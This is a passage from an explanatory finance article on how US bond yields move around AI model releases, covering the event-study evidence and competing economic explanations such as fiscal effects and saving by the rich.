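The experiment was not that clean, because the jobs report pushed yields up in the same week that the AI news may have pushed them down, and the elections changed the outlook for taxes and government spending as well as for data centres. An investor could also expect permit delays to slow construction for the next few years and still think AI will make the economy of 2040 much more productive. The forward rate is a better test of the borrowing explanation, since AI companies sell so many long bonds, but the evidence there is mixed. Kim and Wright's term premium fell from 0.91 points on 2 November to 0.87 on 6 November. In Lu and Xia's study, one AI bond sale usually has an effect of about that size, but in the opposite direction.

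Both tests also lack statistical power. If ING's strategists are right that AI had added 0.27 percentage points to the ten-year yield, a scare that wiped out a quarter of that would lower the yield by about 7 basis points. In the Federal Reserve data, the yield moved by 5 to 7 basis points on three of the four trading days from 30 July to 4 August, when there was no comparable scare. Yield changes over a single day or week can therefore hardly show whether AI accounted for a fifth of the rise or none of it, although they would be more informative about a claim that AI accounted for most of it.

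Comparing yields over a longer period avoids some of that noise. The ten-year real yield was around 2.9% at the start of October and 2.90% on 4 December, even though AI shares fell heavily in between. If optimism about AI had accounted for most of the year's rise in real yields, at least some of that rise should have reversed, unless good news about the rest of the economy happened to offset the effect.

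## What happens to bond yields when AI companies release new models?

A single AI scare is hard to learn from because many other things move yields in the same week. An event study instead averages over many pieces of dated news. Jobs reports and oil prices push yields up around some of the dates and down around others, so their effects partly cancel out, while an effect that always goes in the same direction remains. Andrews and Farboodi used this method on the dates when leading companies released new AI models, and found lower yields. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews recalls thinking that if they found anything, it might be rising growth expectations, which in standard theory mean higher yields.

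### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 dates between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. On each date, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new version of its main model. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four companies because their models were most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare answers from different models. They study bonds instead of shares because a Treasury bond's payments are fixed, so a change in its price mostly reflects a change in how investors discount those payments.

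For each release they number the trading days around it, from −15 to +15 in a short window and from −30 to +30 in a long one, with the release on day 0. A regression then estimates how much yields typically change on each numbered day:

$$\Delta y_t = \sum_{\tau}\sum_{j=-b}^{b}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[t=\tau+j]+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\Delta y_t$ is the change in the yield on day $t$, each $\tau$ is a release date, $b$ is 15 or 30, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the change that the releases don't explain. The term $\mathbf{1}[t=\tau+j]$ equals one if day $t$ comes $j$ trading days after release $\tau$, and zero otherwise. The sum of the $\alpha_j$ is the total change over the window.

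Some days fall within the windows of more than one release. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, three trading days before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. The regression therefore treats the change in yields on the 24th as the sum of a day 0 effect for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a day −3 effect for GPT-4.5, and the effects of any other releases whose windows include that day, such as xAI's Grok 3 a week earlier.

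On average, bond yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities around the release of new AI models. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and yields were still lower about six weeks after it. TIPS yields also fell.

Some summaries wrongly state that bond prices fell. One is MIT Sloan's article on an earlier version of the paper, which correctly reports that yields fell. A drop of 10 basis points in yield raises the price of a thirty-year bond with a single payment by about 3%.

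### Could the fall be a coincidence?

A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, shows why the statistical significance of the fall in yields is borderline. Suppose the ten-year yield moves by about 6 basis points on a typical day, in a random direction. Over the short window, those moves add up to a typical drift of about 33 basis points, and averaging over 30 separate windows reduces this to 6. For the long window, the averaged figure is about 8.5. A fall of 10 to 15 basis points is therefore around twice the noise in the short window, which is roughly the usual standard for statistical significance, but less than twice the noise in the long one.

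Andrews and Farboodi use two tests that remain valid with so few events. In the permutation test, they pick random trading days, as many in each calendar year as there were real releases, and run the same regression on these fake dates. They repeat this 5,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions that produce a change at least as extreme as the real one, so a low value makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

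This test assumes that release dates are random within each year, which would be wrong if companies hurry to respond to each other's releases. The time-shift test instead assumes that yield changes behave in much the same way throughout the period. It keeps the real release dates, shifts the yield history by up to 199 trading days in either direction, and checks whether yields fall more around releases in the true alignment than in the shifted ones. Because the test needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, Andrews and Farboodi left out the final eight releases.

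They test many maturities of two kinds of bond, and with enough tests some result will look significant by chance. The table gives p-values corrected for this. Economists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05 and marginally significant if it is below 0.10.

| Releases | Test | Short window | Long window |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
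| 17 after which forecasters expected general AI sooner | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| The same 17 | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 after which they expected it later | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| The same 13 | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases together, only one of the four p-values is below 0.05. Andrews and Farboodi prefer the long window in principle because it catches more of the information that leaks early. They also suggest that one could focus on the short window because most of the movement happens within it, which is reasonable, except that they learned this from the same data. They note that doubling the smaller p-value gives a single p-value for both windows. The result is 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test, so the evidence from all 30 releases is suggestive but not strong.

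### Good and bad news about AI progress

The results are stronger for the 17 releases around which forecasters came to expect general AI sooner. A new model can disappoint, so an average over all releases may mix good and bad news about AI. To separate the two, Andrews and Farboodi use Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts of future events. In response to the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), forecasters predict when a single system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. Andrews and Farboodi compare the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after it. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell around the releases where it moved earlier and did not change significantly around the others.

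A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, especially when the second has only 13 members. A more direct test is whether yields fell more around the releases that brought the forecast date forward more. In the short window they tended to, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS and 0.50 for ordinary ten-year Treasuries, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. The corrected p-value for all maturities is 0.003. In the long window the correlations are only 0.22 and 0.15, and the corrected p-value is 0.44.

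The forecasts are also a noisy measure of AI news. A new chatbot is little evidence of progress in robotics, which the question requires. The median forecast was August 2033 at the end of 2024 and October 2033 in October 2025, despite a dozen major releases in between. By July 2026, the median on Metaculus had moved to November 2030.

If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields didn't rise around the 13 slower releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that these releases weren't really bad news. They looked at another Metaculus question, on whether human-level AI will exist before 2040. The forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases, but it also rose around the other 13, by 0.5 points. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because the averages come almost entirely from releases in 2022 and 2023. The probability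 has been above 95% since autumn 2023, so it has had little room to rise.

### Other prices

Andrews and Farboodi ran the same regression on several other prices, using the long window.

| Price | Around the 17 faster releases | Around the 13 slower releases |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal Treasury yields | Fall at all maturities | Small, insignificant falls |
| TIPS yields | Fall, most at short maturities | Little change |
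| Breakeven inflation | Small rise at short maturities, fall at the longest | Falls, often marginally significant |
| Corporate bond yields | Fall | Little change |
| Corporate yields minus Treasury yields | Small, insignificant fall | Rise significantly |
| S&P 500 and Nvidia shares | Little change | Little change |

Corporate yields fell along with Treasury yields, so the effect isn't limited to government debt. The dollar and the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern.

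The result for Nvidia is awkward. Several of the companies in the study want its chips, so one would expect good news about AI to affect its share price before it affected the Treasury market. But Nvidia's share price varies so much from day to day that this method could easily miss a modest effect.

TIPS yields fell most at short maturities, which is also odd, because news about growth a decade away should mainly affect distant forward rates. A fall in the two-year real yield looks more like a change in what investors expect from the Federal Reserve. But real forward rates beyond the tenth year also fell, by about 0.1 percentage points relative to other dates across all 30 releases, and only 1.3% of the random draws in the permutation test produced a larger fall.

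### Problems with the design

One worry is that yields began to fall two to three weeks before the releases. A few outsiders test models early, but they are unlikely to have moved the Treasury market a week or two before they got access. The evaluation group METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before its release, and the British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in advance.

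Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, report that the ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points in a three-day window around 17 model releases, and by 9.0 basis points in a fifteen-day window. If most of the fall happens within three days, a slow drift with some other cause is less likely to explain it, but the paper gives no p-values.

Overlapping windows are a harder problem. The 30 long windows total 1,830 days, but the whole period has about 800 trading days, so an average day belongs to more than two windows. In 2025, the companies released models on 16 dates, and all but about ten trading days were within 15 trading days of a release, which left almost no quiet period for comparison. The regression can separate overlapping effects only if they add together and every release has the same effect. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge this, and reasonably prefer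 an imperfect correction to none.

With so few events, one unusual episode could also produce the result. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, two trading days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. Bank failures send investors into safe bonds. If this one lowered yields by 60 basis points, it would lower an average over 30 dates by 2 basis points. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated the analysis leaving out each date in turn, then every possible pair and trio. The fall in yields around the 17 releases stays similar when they drop any one date. When they drop two or three, yields still fall, but for some combinations the result is no longer statistically significant.

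Other news is harder to rule out. Andrews and Farboodi control for surprises in economic data, expected stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news, and the fall in yields around the 17 releases remains significant at longer maturities. It also remains significant at those maturities when they draw the fake dates only from days with scheduled events, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, technology conferences or Treasury auctions. So companies probably didn't produce the result by timing their releases around such events. But these controls can't capture all other news, and the tariff announcements of early April 2025 fall within the short windows around both Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1.

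The effect is also suspiciously large. Thirty falls of 10 basis points add up to three percentage points. The ten-year yield began 2026 at 4.19%, so if all the falls were permanent, it would have been about 7% without the releases. Either much of the effect fades after the roughly six weeks that the study covers, or other news pushed yields up by a similar amount, or the estimates are too high.

### How the paper changed

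The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), analysed 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 and found that bond yields fell by an average of more than 12 basis points. Its abstract suggested that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. The 2026 version treats lower expected growth as only one of several possible explanations, some of which fit with faster growth.

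Andrews and Farboodi originally ended their sample at the end of 2024 to avoid the tariff announcements and other policy changes of 2025. The newer version has more data but no longer avoids those changes, and over half of its dates are from 2025. Yields do fall around the 17 faster releases in all three periods they examine separately (up to the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025), though these estimates are less precise.

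They also changed some of the dates. Grok 1.5 moved from 28 March to 15 May 2024, and Gemini 2.0 moved from December 2024 to the end of January 2025. For OpenAI's o1, they now use the September 2024 preview instead of the full release in December. DeepSeek's three models are no longer included. Each choice is defensible, and it is encouraging that yields fall in both versions. But changes of this size put a release in a completely different window, and p-values don't account for researchers' freedom to make such changes.

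In the September 2025 version, yields moved no more than usual around model releases, but they fell more consistently. This remains puzzling, because if investors learn a lot from new models, yields should move more than usual, up after some releases and down after others. Andrews and Farboodi wrote that they had expected this larger movement in both directions.

### Open and closed models

All the models in the main 2026 sample are closed, meaning that the companies don't release the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Meta, DeepSeek and others have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with 24 closed and 23 open models from late 2022 to 2025.

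Fifteen trading days after the release of a closed model, the thirty-year yield had fallen by 13 to 18 basis points relative to its trend, depending on the specification. After the release of an open model, it had risen by 11 to 15. The gap is statistically significant (p < 0.01). It is about half as large for thirty-year TIPS. When Björkegren pools all 47 models, the average effect is close to zero.

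The rise after open releases is the less certain half of this finding. When he uses median changes instead of the regression, the rise mostly stays within the range that random dates would produce, and it is harder to distinguish from the trend when he controls for other news. Some open and closed releases are also so close together that their effects are hard to separate. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss on the same day in August 2025 as Anthropic released its closed Claude Opus 4.1. DeepSeek released its open R1 model on 20 January 2025, but Nvidia's record one-day loss of $589 billion in market value came a week later, just before Google and OpenAI released closed models.

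If the difference between open and closed models is real, AI progress in general doesn't lower yields, since both use much the same technology. Björkegren suggests that open models may let many more firms invest in AI, which would increase demand for funds, or that investors expect the two kinds to have different effects on growth or on the risk of catastrophe. He also acknowledges that the dates may coincide with unrelated market moves.

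Open models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, but he finds no meaningful difference in yields based on a model's performance or its distance from the frontier. He also finds no meaningful difference based on whether Metaculus forecasters moved their date earlier or later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. However, the two samples differ. When Andrews and Farboodi add 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to theirs, yields still fall around the releases that moved the forecast date earlier, but the result is less statistically significant.

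### Forward rates on release days

PIMCO avoids most of the overlap by looking only at release days themselves. It tracks the real forward rate for the five years that begin five years from now, as a rough proxy for the neutral rate, because short-term ups and downs in the economy should have faded by then. Between January 2023 and mid-2026, the forward rate rose by about 100 basis points overall. It fell by a total of about 100 basis points on the 43 days when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released a significant new model, so it rose by about 200 on all other days. PIMCO concludes that AI news has led investors to expect a lower neutral rate.

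PIMCO gives no significance test, but a rough one is possible. If the forward rate moves by about 6 basis points on a typical day, the changes on 43 random days would add up to less than 80 basis points in either direction 95% of the time. A total fall of 100 basis points would be unusual, though this result depends on which releases PIMCO counted as important.

Its conclusion about the neutral rate is less certain, because a forward rate includes a term premium. PIMCO estimates that lower term premiums explain about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases. If they also explain about half of the fall in this forward rate, investors lowered the real short-term rate they expect by only about 50 basis points over 43 releases.

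News about AI also arrives on other days. Lu and Xia found, for example, that yields tend to rise on days when big technology companies announce bond sales. Yields could therefore fall whenever a company releases a model even if AI has raised them overall.

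## Can falling bond yields be a sign of faster expected growth?

In standard theory, real yields fall when investors expect slower growth or see less risk of extinction, and a better AI model is an odd reason for either. Andrews and Farboodi calculated how much investors' beliefs would have to change to explain the falls in yields around model releases, and the required changes are so large that they are hard to believe. Several economists have proposed ways that good news about AI could lower yields even while investors expect faster growth.

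### If one household stood for everyone

The calculation uses a version of the Ramsey rule, in which a single household stands for the whole economy. To concentrate on the long-run effects of AI, it takes the real forward rate for the period from year 10 to a later year $n$:

$$f_n = \rho + \delta + \frac{\mu}{\sigma} - \frac{(n-10)\,\text{Var}}{2\sigma^2} + \text{influences other than AI}$$

As before, $\rho$ is impatience and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Here $\mu$ is the long-run consumption growth that investors expect from AI, and Var is their uncertainty about it. The new term, $\delta$, is the yearly chance of an event after which investments stop mattering to their owners. That could be extinction, or an economy so rich that nobody has any use for more money.

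The uncertainty term grows with $n$ because a mistake about a permanent growth rate compounds every year. If new models had mainly made investors less sure about growth, forward rates for the most distant years would have fallen most. Instead, they fell by about the same amount for every $n$ from 11 to 20, so Andrews and Farboodi conclude that uncertainty contributed very little.

That leaves $\delta$ and $\mu$. The forward rate fell by 0.098 percentage points per release, relative to other dates. If extreme events explain the whole fall, each release lowered their yearly chance by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points when scaled to 30 releases. If growth explains the whole fall, and $\sigma$ is 0.5, each release lowered expected yearly consumption growth by 0.049 points, or 1.47 points for all 30.

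Consumption per person normally grows by roughly 2% a year, so a fall of 1.47 points would eliminate most of that growth. A higher $\sigma$ implies an even larger fall. With $\sigma$ at 1, expected growth would have fallen by 2.9 points, and investors would now expect consumption to shrink in the long run. A fall in expected growth would also be strange because yields fell most around the releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

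The figures for extreme events are no easier to accept. A yearly chance can fall by 2.9 points only if it was at least 2.9% to begin with, which amounts to a 45% chance over twenty years. If a normal real yield is 3%, investors who believed this in late 2022 would have wanted almost 6%, but the thirty-year real yield was 1.6%. (Both totals assume that none of the falls later reversed, which is doubtful.)

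Bond prices also provide direct evidence that extreme events can't be the only cause. Extinction would make a TIPS and an ordinary Treasury equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion and leave breakeven inflation unchanged. But ordinary Treasuries rose relative to TIPS around the releases, and the difference was marginally significant at maturities of nine years or more.

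Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the sizes surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. One assumption is that markets are complete, meaning people can insure against every risk. A truck driver could then buy insurance today against losing his job to AI, and everybody would share in the gains. In reality he can't buy such insurance, so it matters who owns the bonds and who owns the AI companies.

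### When bondholders miss the gains

In a hypothetical economy, shareholders and workers each do half of the consuming. AI will raise shareholders' consumption by 23% next year and lower workers' by 1%, so total consumption will grow by 11%. With impatience at 1% and $\sigma$ at 1, a single household expecting its consumption to grow by 11% would want a real interest rate of about 12%. Workers expect to be slightly poorer, so they would lend at about 0%. If their saving sets the price of safe bonds, the real rate is close to zero even though total consumption is expected to grow by 11%.

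Maresca's 2026 model combines fast growth with a safe rate near zero in much the same way. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the extra return that investors require on shares also rises, from 6% to over 20%. As Andrews and Farboodi explain the mechanism, AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets. People who price the safe bond may own few of those assets, or may find that their work is worth less. (They could buy AI shares as a hedge, an idea that Chen (2026) develops in *Hedging the Singularity*.)

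The example works only if the shareholders don't borrow from the workers. People who expect 23% growth would pay much more than 0% for a loan, and their borrowing would push the rate up. So either lenders must refuse them, or their shares must be so risky that they don't want to add debt. The workers must also own enough bonds to affect yields. People who live on their wages hold few Treasuries directly, although pension funds hold many on their behalf.

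If investors wanted that much more compensation for risk, corporate bond yields should rise relative to Treasury yields. Around the 17 releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward, the gap narrowed slightly, if it changed at all. This is weak evidence against the model, because one release changes the odds of such a future only a little and highly rated companies may be safe in it anyway. Maresca's description of the effect on yields as "negative and muted for all maturities" is a bigger difficulty. If AGI itself would have only a muted effect, each chatbot release could hardly lower yields by 10 basis points.

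### A race to be rich before AI arrives

A year earlier, Maresca had published a model in which expecting AI raises interest rates a great deal. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives, and richer households get control of more of the AI labour. Household $i$ receives

$$l_i = \frac{(k_i/K)^{\lambda}}{\int_0^1 (k_j/K)^{\lambda}\,dj}$$

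where $k_i$ is the capital it owns on that day, $K$ is the average, and $\lambda$ measures how much wealth matters. With $\lambda$ at 0, every household gets the same amount. With $\lambda$ at 1, a household that owns 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour.

Households therefore try to get ahead of each other before AI arrives. Since they all do it, none of them gets ahead, and they all give up consumption for nothing. Maresca takes the chance of AI arriving each year from Cotra's forecasts and from Metaculus, and assumes that productivity grows by 30% a year afterwards. The one-year interest rate rises to between 10% and 16% when $\lambda$ is 1, compared with about 3% when $\lambda$ is 0.

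A rush to save raises interest rates here because only capital, not bonds, counts in the formula. Suppose a machine earns 2% a year, and there is a 5% chance that AI arrives within the year and gives the machine's owner control of AI labour worth another $2 for every dollar of capital. The expected return on the machine is then 12%, and nobody will hold a bond that pays less. Meanwhile, the machine's ordinary earnings fall because households have built so many machines.

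The result therefore depends on which assets count as wealth when AI arrives. If a dollar in bonds brought as much AI labour as a dollar in machines, bonds wouldn't have to pay more than machines, and the extra saving would push down the return on both.

Both of Maresca's papers assume that AI will enrich the owners of capital. In the 2025 model, anyone can still become an owner by buying capital now, so bonds have to pay more to attract buyers. In the 2026 model, the people who price bonds end up without the gains.

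Actual interest rates show no sign of such a race. The short-term real rate in autumn 2026 was between 0.3% and 1.6%, depending on which inflation figure is used, far below 10%. Either investors don't share those forecasts of when AI will arrive, or they don't expect the world's income to be divided according to what each person owned when it arrived. Maresca suspects the average household is much less convinced about AI than the forecasters are.

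### Extra saving by the rich

In Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), yields can fall without anyone becoming poorer. The gains from AI go mostly to owners of capital, who save a larger part of their income as they get richer. Studies of household saving support that assumption. If a shareholder who likes to keep 30% of her wealth in bonds gains $1 million on AI companies, she will want another $300,000 of bonds. If many shareholders do the same, they bid up bond prices, and yields fall.

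In Caballero's model, lower required returns then reduce the cost of investing in AI and keep share prices high, which makes the same people richer again. High valuations can thus move the economy to a state with much more capital. But if investors lose confidence, the process reverses and valuations can collapse.

Interest rates fall only if the extra saving exceeds the extra money that firms want to borrow. That was easier to imagine in 2023 than in 2026, when five technology companies were borrowing enough to affect even the Treasury market.

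Share prices should also rise on good news, since the process starts with capital gains. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia moved much around the releases, but this is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems. If the S&P 500 moves by about 1% on a typical day, chance would move an average over 17 long windows by about 2%. A rise of that size would add a great deal to shareholders' wealth but could have gone undetected.

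The sell-off in November 2026 also fits this explanation poorly. Falling AI shares should make their owners poorer, reduce their saving and raise yields, but the ten-year yield fell that week. Over a few days, though, nervous investors moving into bonds could easily hide the effect of lower saving on yields.

### Safer government debt

Every explanation so far has assumed that Treasuries are perfectly safe. In *America's Risky Debt*, Lustig (2026) argues that investors no longer pay as much extra for that safety as they used to, even if the Federal Reserve and financial regulators still take it for granted. Kung, Lustig and Paron apply this idea to AI, arguing that faster growth would improve the government's finances, so investors would want less compensation for holding its debt and yields could fall.

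Growth improves the government's finances because revenue responds to it much more than spending does. Suppose a government collects 18% of GDP in taxes and spends 20%, not counting interest. If GDP turns out 1% larger, revenue rises by at least 1%, and probably by more as higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Spending hardly changes, because Medicare costs depend mostly on how many people are over 65, and Congress sets much of the rest each year without any automatic link to productivity. If spending doesn't rise, the 1% increase in GDP cuts the deficit before interest by a tenth, from 2% of GDP to 1.8%.

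Social Security is a partial exception. A worker's first pension payment depends on past wages, but later increases only match inflation. Kung, Lustig and Paron estimate that a 1% rise in GDP raises Social Security spending by 0.25% over the first ten years, and by about 0.81% after thirty, when most pensioners' first payments will have been based on the higher wages.

They then value the debt as if it were a share in the government, by adding up the present value of all future primary surpluses. They start from the 30-year budget projection of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The table shows what happens if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than in that projection.

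| Present value | CBO projection | With 0.1 points more growth |
|---|---|---|
| Primary surpluses over the next 30 years | −$12.5 trillion | −$11.2 trillion |
| Primary surpluses after that | $44.6 trillion | $44.6 trillion |
| Total value of the debt | $32.1 trillion | $33.4 trillion |

The debt becomes $1.3 trillion more valuable, a gain of 4%. This calculation already assumes, as standard theory does, that real interest rates rise with growth. If they stayed the same, the gain would be $2.5 trillion. The present value of the surpluses after thirty years doesn't change, because higher interest rates offset the increase from a larger economy.

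The debt can become 4% more valuable only if yields fall. Because its average maturity is about six years, yields would have to fall by roughly 0.7 percentage points. On that rough calculation, a fall of 10 basis points around one release requires investors to expect only about 0.015 points more growth, or a little over 0.4 points for all 30 releases. That much optimism about AI is plausible, and much more so than a 1.47-point fall in expected growth.

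However, the method depends on what Congress does after the thirty years. The CBO projects deficits for that whole period, so all of the debt's value comes from later surpluses that the government has yet to plan. Kung, Lustig and Paron set these surpluses so that their value matches the debt's current market value, then keep them at the same share of GDP when growth improves. But a government with smaller debts could raise taxes by less later. If investors expect that, the $1.3 trillion goes to future taxpayers instead of bondholders.

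Yields may also contain too little risk compensation for the effect to be so large. By the same method, an extra half a point of growth would add $6.5 trillion, or 20%, to the value of the debt, which would require yields to fall by about three percentage points. The whole term premium on a ten-year Treasury was 0.87 points in early November 2026, on Kim and Wright's estimates, and breakeven inflation was already close to 2%. Bondholders never receive more than the promised payments, so once investors regard those as safe, further good news about the budget can't improve what they expect to receive.

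There is better evidence that deficits have some effect on yields. Gómez-Cram, Kung and Lustig (2024), in *Can U.S. Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?*, looked at days when the CBO published cost estimates for proposed laws. Estimates showing large increases in deficits lowered the value of outstanding Treasuries by more than 20% in total between 1997 and 2022, and raised long-term yields by about four percentage points. Yields fell over those years, so either other influences more than offset this rise or some of the effects were temporary. But investors do seem to notice budget news.

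### Default insurance and other tests of the fiscal explanation

If Treasuries became safer around AI releases, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of five-year credit default swaps, which provide this insurance, although five-year yields fell.

A defender such as Brooks could answer that investors fear inflation more than default. In slides from May, Lustig (2026) contrasts the United States with Britain, where yields and the price of default insurance rose together after the government announced £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts in September 2022. According to Gómez-Cram and colleagues, American budget news affects yields mostly by changing expected inflation, the term premium and the convenience yield, rather than default risk. The convenience yield is the return that investors give up because Treasuries are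 safe and easy to trade.

That answer explains the quiet swap market, but it implies that breakeven inflation should fall. Kung, Lustig and Paron would expect, from those earlier results, that lower inflation expectations account for about two-fifths of the fall in yields. Breakevens did fall around the releases in their own study. Around Andrews and Farboodi's 17 faster releases, breakevens fell only at long maturities and rose slightly at short ones. TIPS yields also fell a lot, which lower expected inflation can't explain. The remaining explanation is a lower term premium. That is consistent with PIMCO's estimate that term premiums explain half of the fall, but a term premium can shrink for many reasons.

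Corporate bonds are another problem for the explanation that government debt became safer. If it had and companies' debt hadn't, the gap between their yields should have widened, but it narrowed slightly around the faster releases. Andrews and Farboodi caution that good news about AI may also make some companies safer, which would hide the effect.

Investors may also doubt that AI would help the budget so much. In a working paper, economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve estimate that AI could cut US deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that other effects could cancel more than half of the saving (Bove, 2026). One reason for doubt is that governments tax capital more lightly than labour. The Yale Budget Lab warns that AI could even reduce federal revenue if it shifts income from wages to profits (Fortune, 2026). This makes the fiscal explanation hard to combine with Maresca's or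 Caballero's, since both depend on most of the gains going to owners of capital.

Congress could also give the money away. In 2001 the CBO projected $5.6 trillion of surpluses, but tax cuts that year and in 2003 helped prevent them. Productivity had been growing fast and the budget had been improving in the late 1990s, yet the ten-year real yield reached 4%. Debt was much smaller then, so investors had less to worry about and yields had less room to fall.

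*The silent wager* (Bales, 2026), a paper for the German development bank KfW, simulates how extra growth from AI would affect federal debt. If interest rates stay at 4.3%, the debt reaches 185% of GDP by 2056 without this extra growth, 161% with 0.2 percentage points of it a year, and 139% with 0.4 points. If yields also fall by 0.3 points for every 0.1 points of extra growth, the last two figures drop to 145% and 113%. The simulation assumes this fall in yields, so it can't be evidence that faster growth lowers them, and Bales calls the assumption a tail scenario that conflicts with growth theory. The figures still show why investors who worry about the debt might care about small changes in expected growth.

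### Why didn't yields rise on bad news?

Each of these mechanisms ought to work in reverse. Disappointing AI progress should leave more income with workers, reduce saving by the rich and worsen the government's finances, all of which would raise yields. Yields should also rise in the one-household model. But yields didn't rise around the 13 slower releases.

Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were still mildly good news, and the forecasts of human-level AI before 2040 gave weak support for this. Investors may care less about when AI passes the threshold in the main Metaculus question than about how capable it eventually becomes. Andrews and Farboodi would have liked to use questions on how quickly superintelligence will follow, or when world output will grow by 30% in a year, but these had only 344 and 144 forecasters, against more than 1,900 for the main question. They got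 similar results when they used the 25th and 75th percentile forecasts instead of the median.

Evidence from the corporate bond market doesn't support their suggestion. Corporate yields rose significantly relative to Treasury yields around the 13 releases, and breakeven inflation fell. Investors usually react like this when the economic outlook gets worse. They also tend to buy Treasuries at such times, so a move into safe bonds could have cancelled the rise in yields that bad news about AI would otherwise have caused.

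There may be no puzzle, because a real rise of 10 basis points would be very hard to detect. By the same rough calculation as for all 30 releases, chance alone would move the average over 13 short windows by about 9 basis points.

### What each explanation predicts

Open models could help distinguish between the explanations, if Björkegren is right that long-term yields rise after their release. The benefits of an open model should spread more widely than those of a closed one, beyond the shareholders of a few AI companies. That would weaken the effects that Maresca and Caballero describe, and might let yields rise as standard theory predicts. But open models should raise tax revenue at least as much as closed ones, so the fiscal explanation implies that yields fall after the release of either.

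The fall in short-maturity TIPS yields fits Caballero's explanation best, because richer shareholders would immediately start saving more. A change in what investors expect from the Federal Reserve could also explain the fall. The table compares the predictions with what happened around the 17 faster releases. Several of the predictions are uncertain because most of these models include only safe bonds and shares.

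| Explanation | TIPS yields | Breakeven inflation | Corporate yields minus Treasury yields | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower expected growth | Fall, mainly at long maturities | No clear prediction | Rise | Unclear: lower profits, lower discount rate |
| Lower chance of extinction or unlimited wealth | Fall | No change | No change | Rise |
| Bondholders miss the gains | Fall | No clear prediction | Probably rise | Unclear: higher profits, higher risk premium |
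| Extra saving by the rich | Fall | No clear prediction | Unclear: depends on which bonds they buy | Rise |
| Safer government debt | Fall, but less than nominal yields | Falls | Rise | Probably rise |
| **Observed** | Fell, most at short maturities | Small rise at short maturities, fall at the longest | Small, insignificant fall | Little change |

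## How much future growth do share prices assume?

Shareholders, unlike bondholders, receive more when profits grow, so share prices seem a natural place to look for optimism about AI. The shares of AI-related companies have risen sharply since 2022. To turn a share price into a growth forecast, an analyst has to decide what return investors require and which companies will keep the gains.

### Why faster growth can lower share prices

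Dividing the constant-growth formula by next year's payout gives the price as a multiple of that payout:

$$\frac{P}{D} = \frac{1}{r-g}$$

With $r$ at 7% and $g$ at 4%, a share costs 33 times next year's payout. With $g$ at 4.5%, it costs 40 times, a fifth more. Nobody can forecast the permanent growth rate to within half a point, so sensible investors can disagree widely about what the same share is worth.

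That comparison keeps $r$ fixed, but for the market as a whole $r$ rises with growth. Putting the Ramsey rule, $r = \rho + g/\sigma$, into the formula gives

$$\frac{P}{D} = \frac{1}{\rho + g\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}-1\right)}$$

The table sets $\rho$ to 3% instead of the 1% used for bonds, because shareholders also want compensation for risk.

| σ | P/D if growth is 2% | P/D if growth is 4% |
|---|---|---|
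| 0.5 | 20 | 14 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 |

If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the discount rate rises by twice as much as growth, so good news about the economy makes shares fall. If $\sigma$ is 1, the two effects cancel and the ratio contains no information about growth at all. Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomists usually set $\sigma$ below 1 and finance economists usually set it above 1, so the two groups ought to interpret the same rally in opposite ways. (One sentence of their 2023 draft states the condition backwards. Their example is right, though: the mortgage-based estimate of 0.1 implies that shares fall steeply on news of faster growth.)

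The ratio can also change when expected growth doesn't. With $\sigma$ at 1, it would rise from 33 to 50 if shareholders worried less about risk and accepted a $\rho$ of 2%. A risk of extinction raises $\rho$, which lowers the ratio. This can offset the effect of faster expected growth. If $\sigma$ is 2 and investors come to expect growth of 4% instead of 2%, along with a 1% yearly chance of extinction, the ratio stays at 50. A high ratio therefore doesn't by itself show that investors expect fast growth.

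### From market value to required profits

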